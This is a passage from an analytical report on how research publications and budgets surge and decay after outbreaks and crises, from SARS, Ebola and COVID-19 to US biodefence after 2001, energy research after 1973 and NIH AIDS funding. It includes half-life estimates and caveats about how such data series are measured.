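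Multi-year money distorts the figures more. Congress gave Project BioShield, a US fund for buying vaccines and drugs against attacks, $5.6 billion in one law, and the budget recorded the money in three lumps. Officials could use the FY2004 and FY2005 lumps until FY2008, and the FY2009 lump of $2.2 billion until FY2013. The table shows how the figures around FY2009 change if the money is instead spread evenly over the years it was available.

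| US civilian biodefence, $ million | FY2008 | FY2009 | FY2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely for biodefence, as recorded | 615 | 2,783 | 435 |
| Solely for biodefence, BioShield spread | 1,293 | 1,043 | 870 |
| All programmes, as recorded | 5,455 | 8,176 | 5,654 |
| All programmes, BioShield spread | 6,134 | 6,436 | 6,089 |

Recorded funding solely for biodefence more than quadruples in FY2009 and then falls by 84% the next year. If the BioShield money is spread over the years it was meant to cover, that funding declines in both years. Booking a multi-year sum in its first year therefore exaggerates both the peak and the fall, and makes effort appear to arrive sooner than it did.

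An even spread is only an approximation, and records of actual spending are better where they exist. Sell and Watson's list of BioShield contracts includes an $879 million order for a new anthrax vaccine, which the government cancelled, recovering $877 million. They also listed about $2 billion in transfers out of the fund, including $137 million for pandemic influenza. *Anthrax revisited*, a review of anthrax and biosecurity, nevertheless gives $5.6 billion as the amount the United States "spent".

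About $1.6 billion of the transfers went to BARDA, a federal office that pays for the development of medical countermeasures. Sell and Watson's total includes both BioShield's original money and BARDA's budget, so it seems to count some dollars twice.

NIH grant figures need less correction. Tham notes that the NIH funds multi-year projects in annual instalments, so its yearly figures already spread the money out. A foundation that records whole grants in the year it commits the money would therefore appear to surge more sharply than the NIH, even if both paid scientists at the same rate.

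The size of a measured surge depends partly on which emergency supplements are counted. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) lists supplements of $7.7 billion for H1N1 influenza in 2009, $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016. Sell and Watson left out money that was only for pandemic influenza. Adding the H1N1 money would nearly double their FY2009 total.

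Supplements also differ in how much of the money is new. The Ebola law included $3.7 billion for work abroad, alongside about $9.2 billion for regular global health programmes, according to *The U.S. Global Health Budget* by KFF, an American health policy organisation. The $3.7 billion was emergency money, which did not count towards the legal caps on spending, so Congress did not have to cut other programmes to make room for it. The Zika supplement took seven months to pass, and officials paid for part of the response with money from existing biodefence programmes. A series of new appropriations would therefore date the start of the Zika response too late, while a series of all Zika spending would include money taken from work on another hazard. Showing the series with and without supplements, and checking the budgets of neighbouring programmes, deals with most of these problems.

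The last year in a budget series is often only a request. Franco and Sell's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2011-FY2012* lists a request of $6.42 billion for FY2012, but Sell and Watson later put the actual figure at $5.56 billion. Sell and Watson's final year, FY2014, was 14% above FY2013, mainly because the President had requested money to build a laboratory for animal diseases. Measurements of decay from their tables should stop at FY2012, the last year with actual figures.

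### What the records leave out

A count that misses half of all effort every year still gives the right peak ratio and half-life, but both can be wrong if the missing share changes after the event. The Agriculture Department's biodefence spending is missing from Sell and Watson's first two years and averages about $200 million a year over the next three. This gap makes the starting level too low and the rise too steep.

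Federal series also leave out other payers. *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Watson et al., 2018) covers only federal funding, though it says that state, local and tribal governments and private firms share the responsibility for health security. If a state replaces a lost federal grant from its own budget, the federal series shows decay even though the work has continued. Private firms may respond sooner than governments because they don't have to wait for a budget, so leaving them out probably makes the onset lag look longer.

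Staff records usually leave out contractors. An agency in a hurry may bring in contractors while it advertises permanent jobs, and let them go first when its budget shrinks. Its count of employees will then rise later, peak lower and fall more slowly than its actual workforce. Classified work is harder to correct for, because outsiders can't tell whether it grew faster or slower than public work, so an analyst can only treat the public total as a minimum.

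Late tax filings make giving appear to fall in the most recent years of philanthropic records, so leaving out the newest year or two is safer than trying to scale up their totals.

Other data series end before the decline begins. KFF's *The US Government and Global Health Security* reports that the expansion of American work abroad depended largely on emergency money for Ebola and Zika, much of which was due to run out in FY2019. A series ending in FY2017 would make the increase look lasting. Kagan and colleagues said in 2020 that it was too early to tell whether research on Ebola and MERS would decline as research on SARS had.

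### Which hazards get studied

People build long data series on hazards that received a lot of money or papers. The federal government published no overall biodefence total, as the Bipartisan Commission complained, so outside analysts compiled one by hand every year. Few would do that for a hazard whose funding never changed. Their series also begins in FY2001, which ended 19 days after the September 2001 attacks, so it has only one year of baseline, too little to fit a trend.

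This selection makes surges look more common and larger than they are. If a fraction q of salience events lead to a surge with peak ratio r, and the others change nothing, the average peak ratio over all events is 1 + q(r − 1). With r = 3, a sample of only surges gives an average of 3, but if a quarter of events lead to a surge, the average over all events is 1.5. Kagan and colleagues acknowledged a related limit, that their work covered few diseases and others might have followed different trends.

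Choosing the peak after looking at the data adds a smaller error. If a series is flat and its yearly values vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, the highest of ten years will typically be about 30% above the average, and the next year will usually be lower. An analyst who picked a hazard because of that high year would find a modest surge that then faded completely, even though the underlying level had not changed.

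An analyst can avoid both errors by choosing events with a rule that doesn't depend on the effort that followed, such as taking every outbreak that the WHO declared an international emergency, and by keeping events that drew no response in the average. Running the same calculation on years without an event shows how large an apparent surge can arise by chance. Nearly all the published series fall short of this standard, so a base rate taken from them describes surges that somebody thought worth measuring.

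### A checklist for reading a series of effort

- Find the definition of the hazard, and check that it stays the same from before the event to the last year.
- Look for a strict count as well as a loose one. If they disagree about decay, quote both.
- Find out whether each figure is a request, an appropriation, an award or actual spending, and whether any single year contains money for several.
- Put money into constant prices, and divide papers by the output of the whole field.
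- Check that the series has several years before the event. If it doesn't, treat the peak ratio as a guess.
- Look at the programmes next door for cuts that match the rise.
- Drop the latest year or two if the figures are provisional, and distrust any half-life from less than about ten years of data.
- Ask how the hazard came to be in the sample, and how many similar events are missing from it.

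## How publication counts rise and fall

Publication counts are the longest-running measure of research effort and the easiest to obtain, because databases record the year of every paper and reach back well before most outbreaks. In *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) collected 32,167 articles and reviews on SARS, H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika from the Web of Science, a large index of journals. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the name of each virus and charted the number of papers published each year from 2000 to 2019.

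SARS came before the WHO had a system for declaring international emergencies. Zhang and colleagues chose the other outbreaks because the WHO had declared them emergencies, so the sample could include one that drew no research response. The only declared emergency they left out was polio, declared in 2014, because researchers had already studied it for more than a century.

### How soon papers arrive

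The number of papers on each of the four viruses rose sharply, peaked and then declined. SARS papers reached 716 in 2004, and H1N1 papers reached about 2,200 in 2011. The table gives the time to peak in calendar years, starting from the WHO's declaration or, for SARS, from the WHO's recognition of the disease.

| Outbreak | WHO declaration | Peak year for papers | Time to peak (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
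| SARS | February 2003 (recognition) | 2004 | 1 |
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | 2011 | 2 |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | 2016 | 2 |
| Zika | February 2016 | 2018 | 2 |
| Ebola, DR Congo | July 2019 | No visible rise | – |

Counting from the start of the outbreak would give three years for Zika, which had been spreading in Brazil since April 2015.

Publication counts begin to rise clearly long before they peak. Ballabeni and Boggio (2015), in *Publications in PubMed on Ebola and the 2014 outbreak*, found 888 papers with Ebola in the title in 2014, about 13 times the number in 2013. The growth began in August, the month the WHO declared an emergency, although the outbreak had started the previous December. The lag before growth began was therefore close to zero measured from the declaration, or about eight months measured from the start of the outbreak. COVID-19 papers came faster.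 Zhang and colleagues had collected 3,069 by 9 April 2020, ten weeks after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency.

The peak year depends on which papers are counted. In *Bibliometric Analysis of Ebola Research Indexed in Web of Science and Scopus*, Kawuki, Yu and Musa (2020) counted English-language articles and editorials with Ebola in the title. They found fewer than 100 a year from 2010 to 2013 and a peak of more than 800 in 2015, a peak ratio of at least eight. Their peak came a year earlier than the one Zhang and colleagues found, probably in part because 22% of their Web of Science papers were editorials, which need no new data.

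Commentary can make up a large part of the publications on a hazard. *Analysing published global Ebola Virus Disease research using social network analysis* covers 4,587 Ebola publications from 1976 to 2015. Of these, 55% were original articles and 31% were editorials, news items or letters.

### Outbreaks that drew little research

An Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018, and on 17 July 2019 the WHO declared its second Ebola emergency. By mid-December 2019 the outbreak had caused 3,348 cases and 2,210 deaths. Zhang and colleagues found no visible rise in Ebola papers. The number had been falling since 2016 and fell slightly faster after the new outbreak.

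The series ends five months after the 2019 declaration, too soon to include studies that needed new grants. But the 2014 declaration also came in the summer, and the number of papers rose 13-fold that year. A response even close to that fast would have shown up in the 2019 count.

Earlier Ebola outbreaks also drew little research. The first known one, in 1976, caused more than 600 cases but led to only a few papers. *Mapping the global evidence base of bundibugyo ebolavirus disease* (Boatemaa, Osei and Forkuo, 2026) reports fewer than 50 papers a year on Ebola viruses between 2007 and 2013, despite outbreaks of the Bundibugyo species in Uganda in 2007 and the DR Congo in 2012. Of these five outbreaks, only the West African one led to a clear surge.

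The West African epidemic was far larger than the others, with about 28,600 cases, a few of which reached Britain and the United States. Zhang and colleagues suggest that news reports of those few cases partly explain why European and North American researchers took an interest. It is impossible to tell from one epidemic whether its size or its arrival in rich countries mattered more.

Few people outside the affected regions heard about the small outbreaks, so those barely count as salience events. The 2019 emergency does, because the WHO gave it its highest status. An official declaration therefore does not guarantee a surge in papers.

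### How fast papers fade

Kagan and colleagues measured each disease's share of all medical and biological papers. They found that SARS research dropped sharply after 2005 and that swine flu research followed a similar course. The shares for HIV, hepatitis B and C, and influenza as a whole had no such peaks. MERS, a coronavirus disease that appeared in 2012, never attracted much research, and its highest share was less than a sixteenth of the SARS peak.

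The peak and the total are enough for a rough half-life for SARS. Zhang and colleagues counted 5,685 SARS papers in all. Suppose the number fell by the same percentage every year from 2004 to 2019, with a fraction r left from one year to the next, and let N be the number of papers in 2003. Then

716 × (1 − r¹⁶) ÷ (1 − r) = 5,685 − N

N lies between 0 and 716 because 2004 was the peak. That puts r between 0.87 and 0.90, and the half-life between about five and six years. The decline was probably steeper at first and slower later, in which case the number of papers halved sooner than this. Chinese researchers responded quickly and then steadily lost interest, while American researchers kept up their work for longer.

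The same method works for the 3,865 Web of Science papers that Kawuki and colleagues counted from 2010 to 6 June 2020. If 70 papers a year appeared before the epidemic and between 400 and 800 in 2014, the half-life after the 2015 peak was roughly three to four and a half years. Subtracting the 70 papers a year as a baseline shortens that estimate by about half a year. The half-life for H1N1 is harder to estimate because some papers on it appeared before 2009, and the total does not show how many.

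### COVID-19

Two counts cover the first three years of the pandemic. Tian, Balmer and Tan (2023), in *COVID-19 lessons to protect populations against future pandemics*, searched PubMed for English-language articles. Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, searched titles in Dimensions, a broader database, and counted journal articles separately from preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

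| Year | PubMed articles (Tian and colleagues) | Journal articles (Whitaker and colleagues) | Preprints (Whitaker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 72,147 | 118,244 | 32,183 |
| 2021 | 127,549 | 171,298 | 22,088 |
| 2022 | 94,602 | 150,744 | 13,879 |

The number of articles peaked in 2021 in both databases, one year after the declaration. The fall from 2021 to 2022 implies a half-life of 2.3 years in PubMed and 5.4 years in Dimensions, but one year of decline is far too short a period to show which estimate is better. Tian and colleagues seem to have searched at the start of 2023, since they found only 397 papers for that year. PubMed may not yet have listed all the papers from 2022, which would make its decline look too steep.

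Honorato-Cia, Cacho-Asenjo and colleagues (2025), in *Long COVID Research, 2020–2024*, found 389,571 COVID-19 publications in PubMed from March 2020 to December 2024. Subtracting Tian and colleagues' figures for 2020 to 2022 leaves about 95,000 for 2023 and 2024 together, an average of under 48,000 a year, or 37% of the 2021 peak. If the number fell by the same percentage in both years, it was about 59,000 in 2023 and 37,000 in 2024, and the annual count was halving about every year and a half from 2022.

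The subtraction combines two different searches. Honorato-Cia and colleagues, for example, included papers in every language. If their search found 5% more papers for the first three years than Tian and colleagues' search, the remainder would drop from 95,000 to about 80,000. The fall after 2022 was steep in either case. Neither search covers 2025 or 2026, which would show whether the number is settling.

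Preprints rose and fell faster than journal articles. They peaked at more than 4,000 in May 2020, four months after the declaration, and their yearly numbers had a half-life of about 1.6 years. Journal articles stayed at about 10,000 a month from May 2020 to the end of 2022. Over the same period, media and social media attention per article fell to about a tenth of its level in the first wave. Journal publishing therefore stayed high for at least two years after attention had dropped sharply.

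Publications on some topics peaked later than the total. Research on long COVID, the symptoms that persist after infection, made up only 2.3% of the total. Case reports on it peaked in July 2022, papers on diagnosis in December 2022 and papers on treatment in March 2023. These later peaks can be hard to see in a total dominated by the early months.

Preprint counts also overstate the amount of finished research. After adjusting for how long each preprint had been available, Whitaker and colleagues found that preprints from 2019 reached journals at a rate 62% higher than COVID-19 preprints did.

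### Did Ebola research peak again in 2020?

Boatemaa and colleagues found about 246 Ebola publications in 2016, 793 in 2020 and around 360 in 2022. These counts seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found a decline after 2016. They would also mean that the 2018–2020 outbreak did produce a surge, but a late one.

COVID-19 papers that mention Ebola could explain much of the 2020 peak, because papers about a pandemic might cite earlier epidemics, and a search that looks beyond titles counts them as Ebola research. MERS shows how large this effect can be. Al-Halhouli, Albagdady and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Symptoms of Infectious Diseases*, found that about 70% of PubMed papers mentioning MERS from 2000 to 2020 appeared in 2020, eight years after the disease emerged.

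Ebola papers have a similar bulge. Kou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the research landscape of antibody therapy for Ebola virus disease*, collected 1,350 papers by searching beyond titles and found that yearly output peaked around 2020. One of the five main themes linked Ebola with COVID-19 and HIV. Reviews outnumbered original articles in 2020 and 2021, which is unusual for this literature. Some of the rise was probably real growth in Ebola research, though, because trials during the 2018–2020 outbreak had found that two antibody treatments saved more lives than an older one.

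Boatemaa and colleagues suggest that COVID-era money for research on haemorrhagic fevers and continuing investigations of the Congolese outbreak contributed to the 2020 peak. The investigations are a plausible cause, but the money is a less plausible one because a grant made in response to COVID-19 could hardly have produced many Ebola papers by December 2020.

Boatemaa and colleagues' figure for 2016 is also suspiciously low. Kawuki and colleagues found more than 800 papers with Ebola in the title in 2015. Several of the sample searches that Boatemaa and colleagues list require a paper to mention the DR Congo or Uganda, and none of them names Sierra Leone, Liberia or Guinea, the countries at the centre of the 2014 epidemic. Searches like these would miss many papers on West Africa but find those on the later outbreak.

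The two series therefore probably don't conflict. Passing mentions in COVID-19 papers inflate the 2020 count, and the choice of search terms lowers the 2016 count. The title search by Kawuki and colleagues supports this reading because it shows a decline after 2015, but it stops on 6 June 2020. A title search for the whole of 2020, or a repeat of the 2026 search without papers that have COVID-19 in the title, would test this properly.

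The last point in the 2026 series is misleading too. Boatemaa and colleagues describe a further decrease to about 230 papers in 2026, but they ran their main search on 1 May, and at that pace the year would end with nearly 700. The WHO declared the current Bundibugyo emergency on 17 May, after that search, so the count does not measure the response to it.

### Less growth elsewhere

If researchers move to a prominent hazard, work on other subjects may suffer. Whitaker and colleagues looked for this effect in 17.7 million papers from 2019 to 2022. The monthly number of journal articles on subjects other than COVID-19 grew by 7,260 each month in 2019, but by 1,385 each month afterwards. Growth also slowed in medical journals alone and on the two main preprint servers for biology and medicine, but they found no slowdown for preprints overall.

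The size of the slowdown is hard to believe, because the comparison relies on a single year before the pandemic. If monthly output on other subjects had kept rising by 7,260 articles each month, journals would have been publishing about 600,000 such articles a month by the end of 2022, twice the 2019 average. Scientific output has never grown at close to that rate for long. Yearly totals show a more modest slowdown, with articles on other subjects growing by 7.2% in 2020, 4.9% in 2021 and 0.3% in 2022.

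Growth slowed, but COVID-19 research may not be the main reason. Growth was slowest in 2022, when the number of COVID-19 articles was already falling. Closed laboratories, cancelled fieldwork and school closures also held back researchers who never worked on the virus, and some of the work they lost would have reached journals a year or two later.

During the pandemic, papers on subjects related to COVID-19 also became much more likely to appear in high-impact journals. Riccaboni and Verginer (2021) found this in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research* by scoring PubMed's subject headings for how closely they related to COVID-19, then comparing related and unrelated headings before and after it began. The better chance of a high-impact publication gave researchers a reason to move to those subjects even without new grants.

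### The cost of changing subject

Papers can appear within weeks because researchers redirect work, staff and equipment they already have. A virologist can test an existing method on a new virus, and an epidemiologist can fit an old model to new data. Moving to topics further from their existing work is harder.

The Harvard economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to persuade scientists to change subject. He studied grant competitions in which the NIH set aside two to three million dollars for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He based his estimate on how much money each competition offered, how close its topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and which scientists chose to apply. For a 30% change in subject, a common size in his data, a scientist would have to expect about four million dollars, more than any of the NIH's usual grants provide.

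Myers also compared winners with applicants whose equally good proposals went unfunded because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years, about the length of a standard NIH grant. Targeted money can therefore change what researchers study while it lasts, but many return to their old subjects afterwards.

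In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Ryan Hill and colleagues found that researchers' new work has less impact the further it is from their earlier work, including when they moved into COVID-19 research. They call this the pivot penalty. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) describes a similar penalty among scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues and then found it harder to win grants. Those who changed topic had less citation impact, but those who stayed close to their old topics lost more funding, so a move can be worthwhile for the researcher even when the resulting papers have less impact.

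The penalty for changing discipline may begin before a research career does. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) covers applications to PhD programmes at one large American university, which admitted 15% of applicants. Applicants who made an average-sized change of discipline were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted, and students who had made one graduated at a rate about 11% lower. Students who switch may differ in other ways, such as having weaker ties to any one discipline, so the switch may not be the cause. If it is, the penalty will also make it harder to recruit newcomers from distant fields to study a hazard that becomes prominent.

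More than 70,000 COVID-19 papers appeared in the first year despite these costs. Many researchers probably moved only a short distance from their usual subjects, and the rewards were unusually large. COVID-19 journal articles had received an average of 16 citations by March 2023, compared with four for other articles from the same years. A researcher could expect that reward without a four-million-dollar grant, but it shrinks as interest falls and the subject becomes crowded.

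Authorship records also suggest that many researchers work on a disease only briefly. Kagan and colleagues found that authors with more than one paper on a disease averaged 3.5 papers for swine flu and 3.8 for SARS, compared with 6.3 for HIV. The median SARS researcher had been publishing for four years and the median hepatitis C researcher for eight. Part of the gap arises because a year-long outbreak leaves less time to write several papers. Still, a field with few experienced specialists has few people to continue the work when short-term researchers leave.

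### When the hazard remains

SARS disappeared in 2004, so the decline in papers may have been a sensible response to a smaller threat, but it may also have gone too far. The WHO listed SARS and MERS as research priorities in 2017 and 2018, yet Kagan and colleagues found that the two diseases' share of research did not grow.

Research on terrorism, a contrasting case outside disease, expanded greatly after September 2001. In 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security helped to found START, a permanent terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Further attacks also kept the subject prominent, so neither the centre nor the 2001 attacks alone can explain why the research persisted.

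COVID-19 is a better test of whether papers decline while a hazard remains, because the virus still circulates. The number of papers published each year in 2023 and 2024 was less than two-fifths of its peak. About 1% of reported cases were fatal at the end of 2022, compared with about 2% in 2021, and vaccines had made infection less dangerous for most people. Some of the fall in papers is a reasonable response to a milder disease, but research output can clearly decline before a hazard disappears.

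## How research budgets rise and fall

How long a rise lasts varies much more for research budgets than for paper counts. The number of papers published each year on a disease fell to half its peak within about one and a half to six years. The half-life of budgets ranges from about nine months for grants to develop coronavirus vaccines to thirty years or more for AIDS research and US biodefence.

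Most budget records lack a usable baseline. The half-lives below therefore use raw levels, and the extra effort probably faded sooner than they suggest.

### Vaccine grants after COVID-19 and mpox

*Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development* (Fleming, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,439 grants that governments and charities around the world awarded between 2020 and 2025, totaling a little over $6.7 billion. The table counts each grant in the year it began.

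| Year | Coronavirus vaccine grants, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,420 |
| 2021 | 2,140 |
| 2022 | 500 |
| 2023 | 500 |
| 2024 | 110 |
| 2025 | 35 |

Fleming and colleagues give shares of the total for 2020, 2023 and 2024, and the amount for 2025. The 2022 figure is calculated from their finding that $199 million was 40% of that year's money, and the 2021 figure is what remains of the total after subtracting the other years.

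The half-life from 2020 to 2025 is

5 × ln 2 ÷ ln(3,420 ÷ 35) = 5 × 0.693 ÷ 4.58 = 0.76 years

or about nine months. Adjusting for inflation shortens it by less than a month. Leaving out 2025, in case the database is still missing some of that year's grants, lengthens it to ten months. Spreading each grant evenly over three years moves the peak to 2022 but lengthens the half-life only to eleven months, so the way the database dates grants does not explain the collapse.

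Grants that began in 2022 were worth about 85% less than those that began in 2020, but a smaller second wave of funding was under way. Once new variants began to evade the first vaccines, funders started to pay for vaccines that would protect against many coronaviruses, including ones that have not yet infected people. Those grants peaked at $199 million in 2022 and fell to $26 million in 2025, with a half-life of one year. Funding for work on the next pandemic peaked two years later than funding for work on the current one, at about a seventeenth of the size, and faded almost as fast.

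Fleming and colleagues say funding has returned to near its level before the pandemic. That may be true, but their data start in 2020, so they don't show how far funding rose above its earlier level or how much of the increase remains. The data also leave out spending by drug companies and any later grant cancellations, such as those the US government made in 2025.

American politics explains little of the later part of the fall, because grants from other funders dropped almost as steeply as US grants. US grants fell by 99%, from about $620 million a year in 2020–2023 to $6 million in 2025, while the others fell by about 97%, from about $1 billion a year to $29 million.

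Mpox vaccine grants followed a similar path on a smaller scale. They peaked at $169 million in 2023, the year after the disease spread worldwide, then fell to $79 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025, halving about every ten months.

### Energy research after the oil embargo

The oil embargo of 1973 quadrupled the price of oil. In 1974 a group of oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), which has tracked its members' public spending on energy research ever since. These research budgets roughly doubled in real terms between 1974 and 1980. They fell by half between 1980 and 2002, according to *Climate Change 2007*, a review by the United Nations climate science panel, the IPCC.

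The budgets doubled and then lost half in 22 years, so by 2002 they were back at about their 1974 level. Assuming a flat baseline, none of the excess was left.

The fall was steeper in the United States. Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* puts the federal energy technology budget at about $9.9 billion in 1978 and $1.9 billion in 1998, both in 2020 dollars, a decline equivalent to halving every 8.4 years. The data begin in 1978, five years after the embargo, so they can't show when the rise started or how large it was. The federal government created a new energy agency in 1974, another in 1975 and the Department of Energy in 1977, which suggests that funding began to rise a year or two after the embargo.

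The IPCC attributes the fall to cheaper fossil fuels and the end of the Cold War, which made the public less interested in energy planning. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote in 2026 that governments retreated from nuclear research after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and lost confidence that fusion power would arrive soon. The OECD's explanation accounts only for cuts to nuclear research. In the United States, every major category of energy research took a large cut between 1978 and 1998, which fits the IPCC's explanation better.

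The kind of work also mattered, because much of the early American money went to large demonstration projects, such as plants for turning coal into liquid fuel and a fast breeder reactor. One large project is easier to cancel than many small grants worth the same amount, because cutting the grants disappoints many universities.

The IEA members' budgets have since recovered. They fell for four years to $16.6 billion in 2016, according to the IEA's *Declining energy research budgets are a cause for concern* (2017), and then rose for eight years to an estimated $26.8 billion in 2024, according to GreentechLead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation*. The two figures may use different price years. The OECD says public energy research only recently regained its 1981 level. Part of the recovery is estimated, because the US government has sent the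 IEA no official figures for 2016 onwards, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer*. The United States and Japan together made up half of the 2016 total.

Growth in public spending on energy research may already be ending. EERA, an alliance of European energy research bodies, reports that this spending fell worldwide in 2024 and is expected to fall again, by 2%, in 2025.

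Recovering the 1981 level is also a weak test of a lasting increase. Total government research spending in OECD countries nearly tripled in real terms between 1981 and 2024. If energy research spending had grown at the same rate from its 1974 level, it would now be well above its 1981 peak. Against that baseline, the residual level is about 0.7 at most, so the embargo left no lasting increase in energy's share of public research spending.

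The 1973 oil shock may have changed what governments study. Nuclear work fell from 60% of IEA members' energy research in the 1970s to 20% today, according to Enlit, an energy industry outlet. If the 1970s share still held in 1981, spending on other energy research has doubled since then, though probably more because of concern about climate change than the memory of 1973.

### US biodefence after 2001

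Money arrived almost at once after the attacks of September 2001. Congress passed an emergency spending law within a week, and a new fiscal year began in October. The table uses figures from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), which counts both military and civilian programmes. It leaves out BioShield, the vaccine-buying fund, because its multi-year lump sums would distort the yearly totals.

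| $ million, by fiscal year | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 324 | 2,980 | 4,035 | 3,704 | 4,148 | 4,090 | 4,044 |
| Defense | 734 | 1,046 | 1,053 | 1,246 | 1,335 | 1,679 | 1,406 |
| All departments | 1,327 | 4,970 | 5,604 | 6,321 | 7,040 | 6,722 | 6,222 |

Health funding rose ninefold in one year. The total peaked in FY2005, four fiscal years after the attacks, then settled near $6.5 billion.

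The peak ratio depends heavily on whether the totals include the Defense Department, which already had programmes against germ weapons. Adjusted for inflation, the FY2005 total was 4.8 times the FY2001 total, or 8.7 times without Defense. The FY2001 total also seems to include some of the response, because it contains $175 million for the Postal Service, which had little reason to pay for biodefence before letters containing anthrax began to arrive in autumn 2001. Officials probably charged emergency money to the year that was just ending, which would make both ratios too low.

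The plateau lasted to FY2013, when Sell and Watson's civilian total was the same in cash as in FY2006. Only inflation reduced its value, at a rate that would halve it in about 34 years. Funding for programmes solely for biodefence fell faster over the same period, at a rate that would halve it in about 12 years.

For more recent years, analysts have used wider categories. The Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* found that the proposed budget would cut general preparedness programmes, which made up 56% of the total, by 7%. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) puts health department funding for vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures at $6.7 billion in FY2025, excluding emergency supplements. The President requested the same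 total for FY2026, but with 23% more for the NIH and 23% less for the national stockpile.

This category covers chemical and nuclear hazards, pandemic influenza and drug-resistant bacteria, so it can't be used to extend the earlier series. As a rough lower limit, if only a quarter of the $6.7 billion would have counted as biodefence in 2001, the health department's biodefence funding would still be nearly three times its FY2001 level 24 years later, after inflation.

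In the same document, the agencies estimate that they need $66.9 billion over five years, and that funding at the FY2026 level would fall $33.5 billion short. That gap is weak evidence of neglect, because the agencies did not weigh their estimate against any other use of the money.

Grants to states and hospitals did much worse than the total. The Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals plan for disasters, fell from $515 million in 2003 to $275.5 million in 2020, according to *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*, a half-life of about 12 years after inflation. Money for state and local health departments fell by more than 38% between FY2005 and FY2012, according to *Can Merging the Roles of Public Health Preparedness and Emergency Management*. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* puts the fall at 40% from a peak in FY2006 to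 about 2017, so most of the cuts must have come before 2012. After inflation, the half-life is about 8 years on the first estimate and 11 on the second.

Some of this decline may have been reasonable, because starting a programme costs more than running it. Nearly all health departments can now mobilise staff and distribute drugs in an emergency, which they could not do before 2001. But plans and trained staff need upkeep, and *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions* describes a pattern in which one-off money after each disaster brings a short improvement, much of which is then lost. Research funding did better than funding for upkeep. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found that NIH money for prevention rose between 2008 and 2019, while the hospital programme shrank steadily.

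### AIDS research at the NIH

AIDS is the clearest case of research funding that rose for decades and then held steady. Doctors first described the disease in mid-1981, when inflation was eroding the NIH budget. Some researchers started work at once, but the NIH had to fund them with money taken from other subjects. Congress first added money for AIDS research in July 1983, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991). That supplement provided about $9 million of the $21.7 million the NIH spent on AIDS that year.

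The steep rise began in 1986, when Congress first set aside AIDS money in the NIH's regular budget. NIH AIDS funding then grew by 81% to 111% a year until 1988, and by about 25% a year in the next two years. The onset lag is two years measured to the first new money and five measured to the regular budget. It looks shorter if counted from 1985, when the illness and death of the actor Rock Hudson brought the disease to many Americans' attention for the first time.

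The Institute of Medicine concluded that the NIH's usual method of waiting for good proposals was too slow for AIDS. In 1982 the agency spent 47% of its AIDS money in its own laboratories, compared with about 12% of its other money. By 1986 more than half was going out through contracts, which let officials specify the work. The agency also sped up its reviews and funded some lower-scoring proposals. Steckel's *Federal expenditures for HIV research, education, prevention, medical care, and cash assistance* reports that research spending across the whole government rose from $4 million in 1982 to $1,142 million in 1990, doubling about once a year on average.

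Most of the NIH's AIDS funding was new money. AIDS accounted for 18.5% of the growth in the agency's budget between 1981 and 1990, and funding for its other research still grew by about 16% after inflation.

NIH funding for AIDS research rose from $807 million in FY1991 to $2,716 million in FY2003 and $2,921 million in FY2005, then stayed almost flat in cash terms (Johnson 1998, *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs*; Johnson 2007, a later edition of the same report). An apparent 30% jump in FY1992 came mostly from Congress breaking up the agency responsible for mental health and addiction and moving most of its AIDS work to the NIH. If the NIH and the parts of the old agency are counted together in both years, the growth was about 3%.

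The rise in AIDS funding after 1990 mostly followed the growth of the NIH as a whole. AIDS made up 9.8% of the agency's budget in 1990, about 12% in 1998 and 10% in 2003. Adjusted for inflation, AIDS funding seems to have peaked around FY2004, about 23 years after the first cases, and had fallen about 7% by FY2007. At that rate it would halve in about 30 years, but three years of decline are too few to measure a half-life properly.

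Total AIDS spending followed a different trend from research funding because the cost of treating patients grew much faster than spending on research and prevention. Research and prevention fell from 51% of the health department's AIDS spending in FY1992 to about 24% in FY2007.

### The series side by side

| Series | Onset lag | Time to peak | Peak ratio | Half-life, raw level | Residual level |
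|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus vaccine grants | Under 1 year | Under 1 year | Unknown | 9 months | Unknown |
| Mpox vaccine grants | Unknown | 1 year | Unknown | 10 months | Unknown |
| US energy research | Probably 1–2 years | Unknown | Unknown | 8 years | Unknown |
| IEA members' energy research | Probably 1–2 years | 7 years | About 2 | 22 years | About 1 in 2002 |
| State preparedness grants | New programme | 4–5 years | No baseline | 8–11 years | No baseline |
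| Hospital preparedness grants | New programme | About 2 years | No baseline | 12 years | No baseline |
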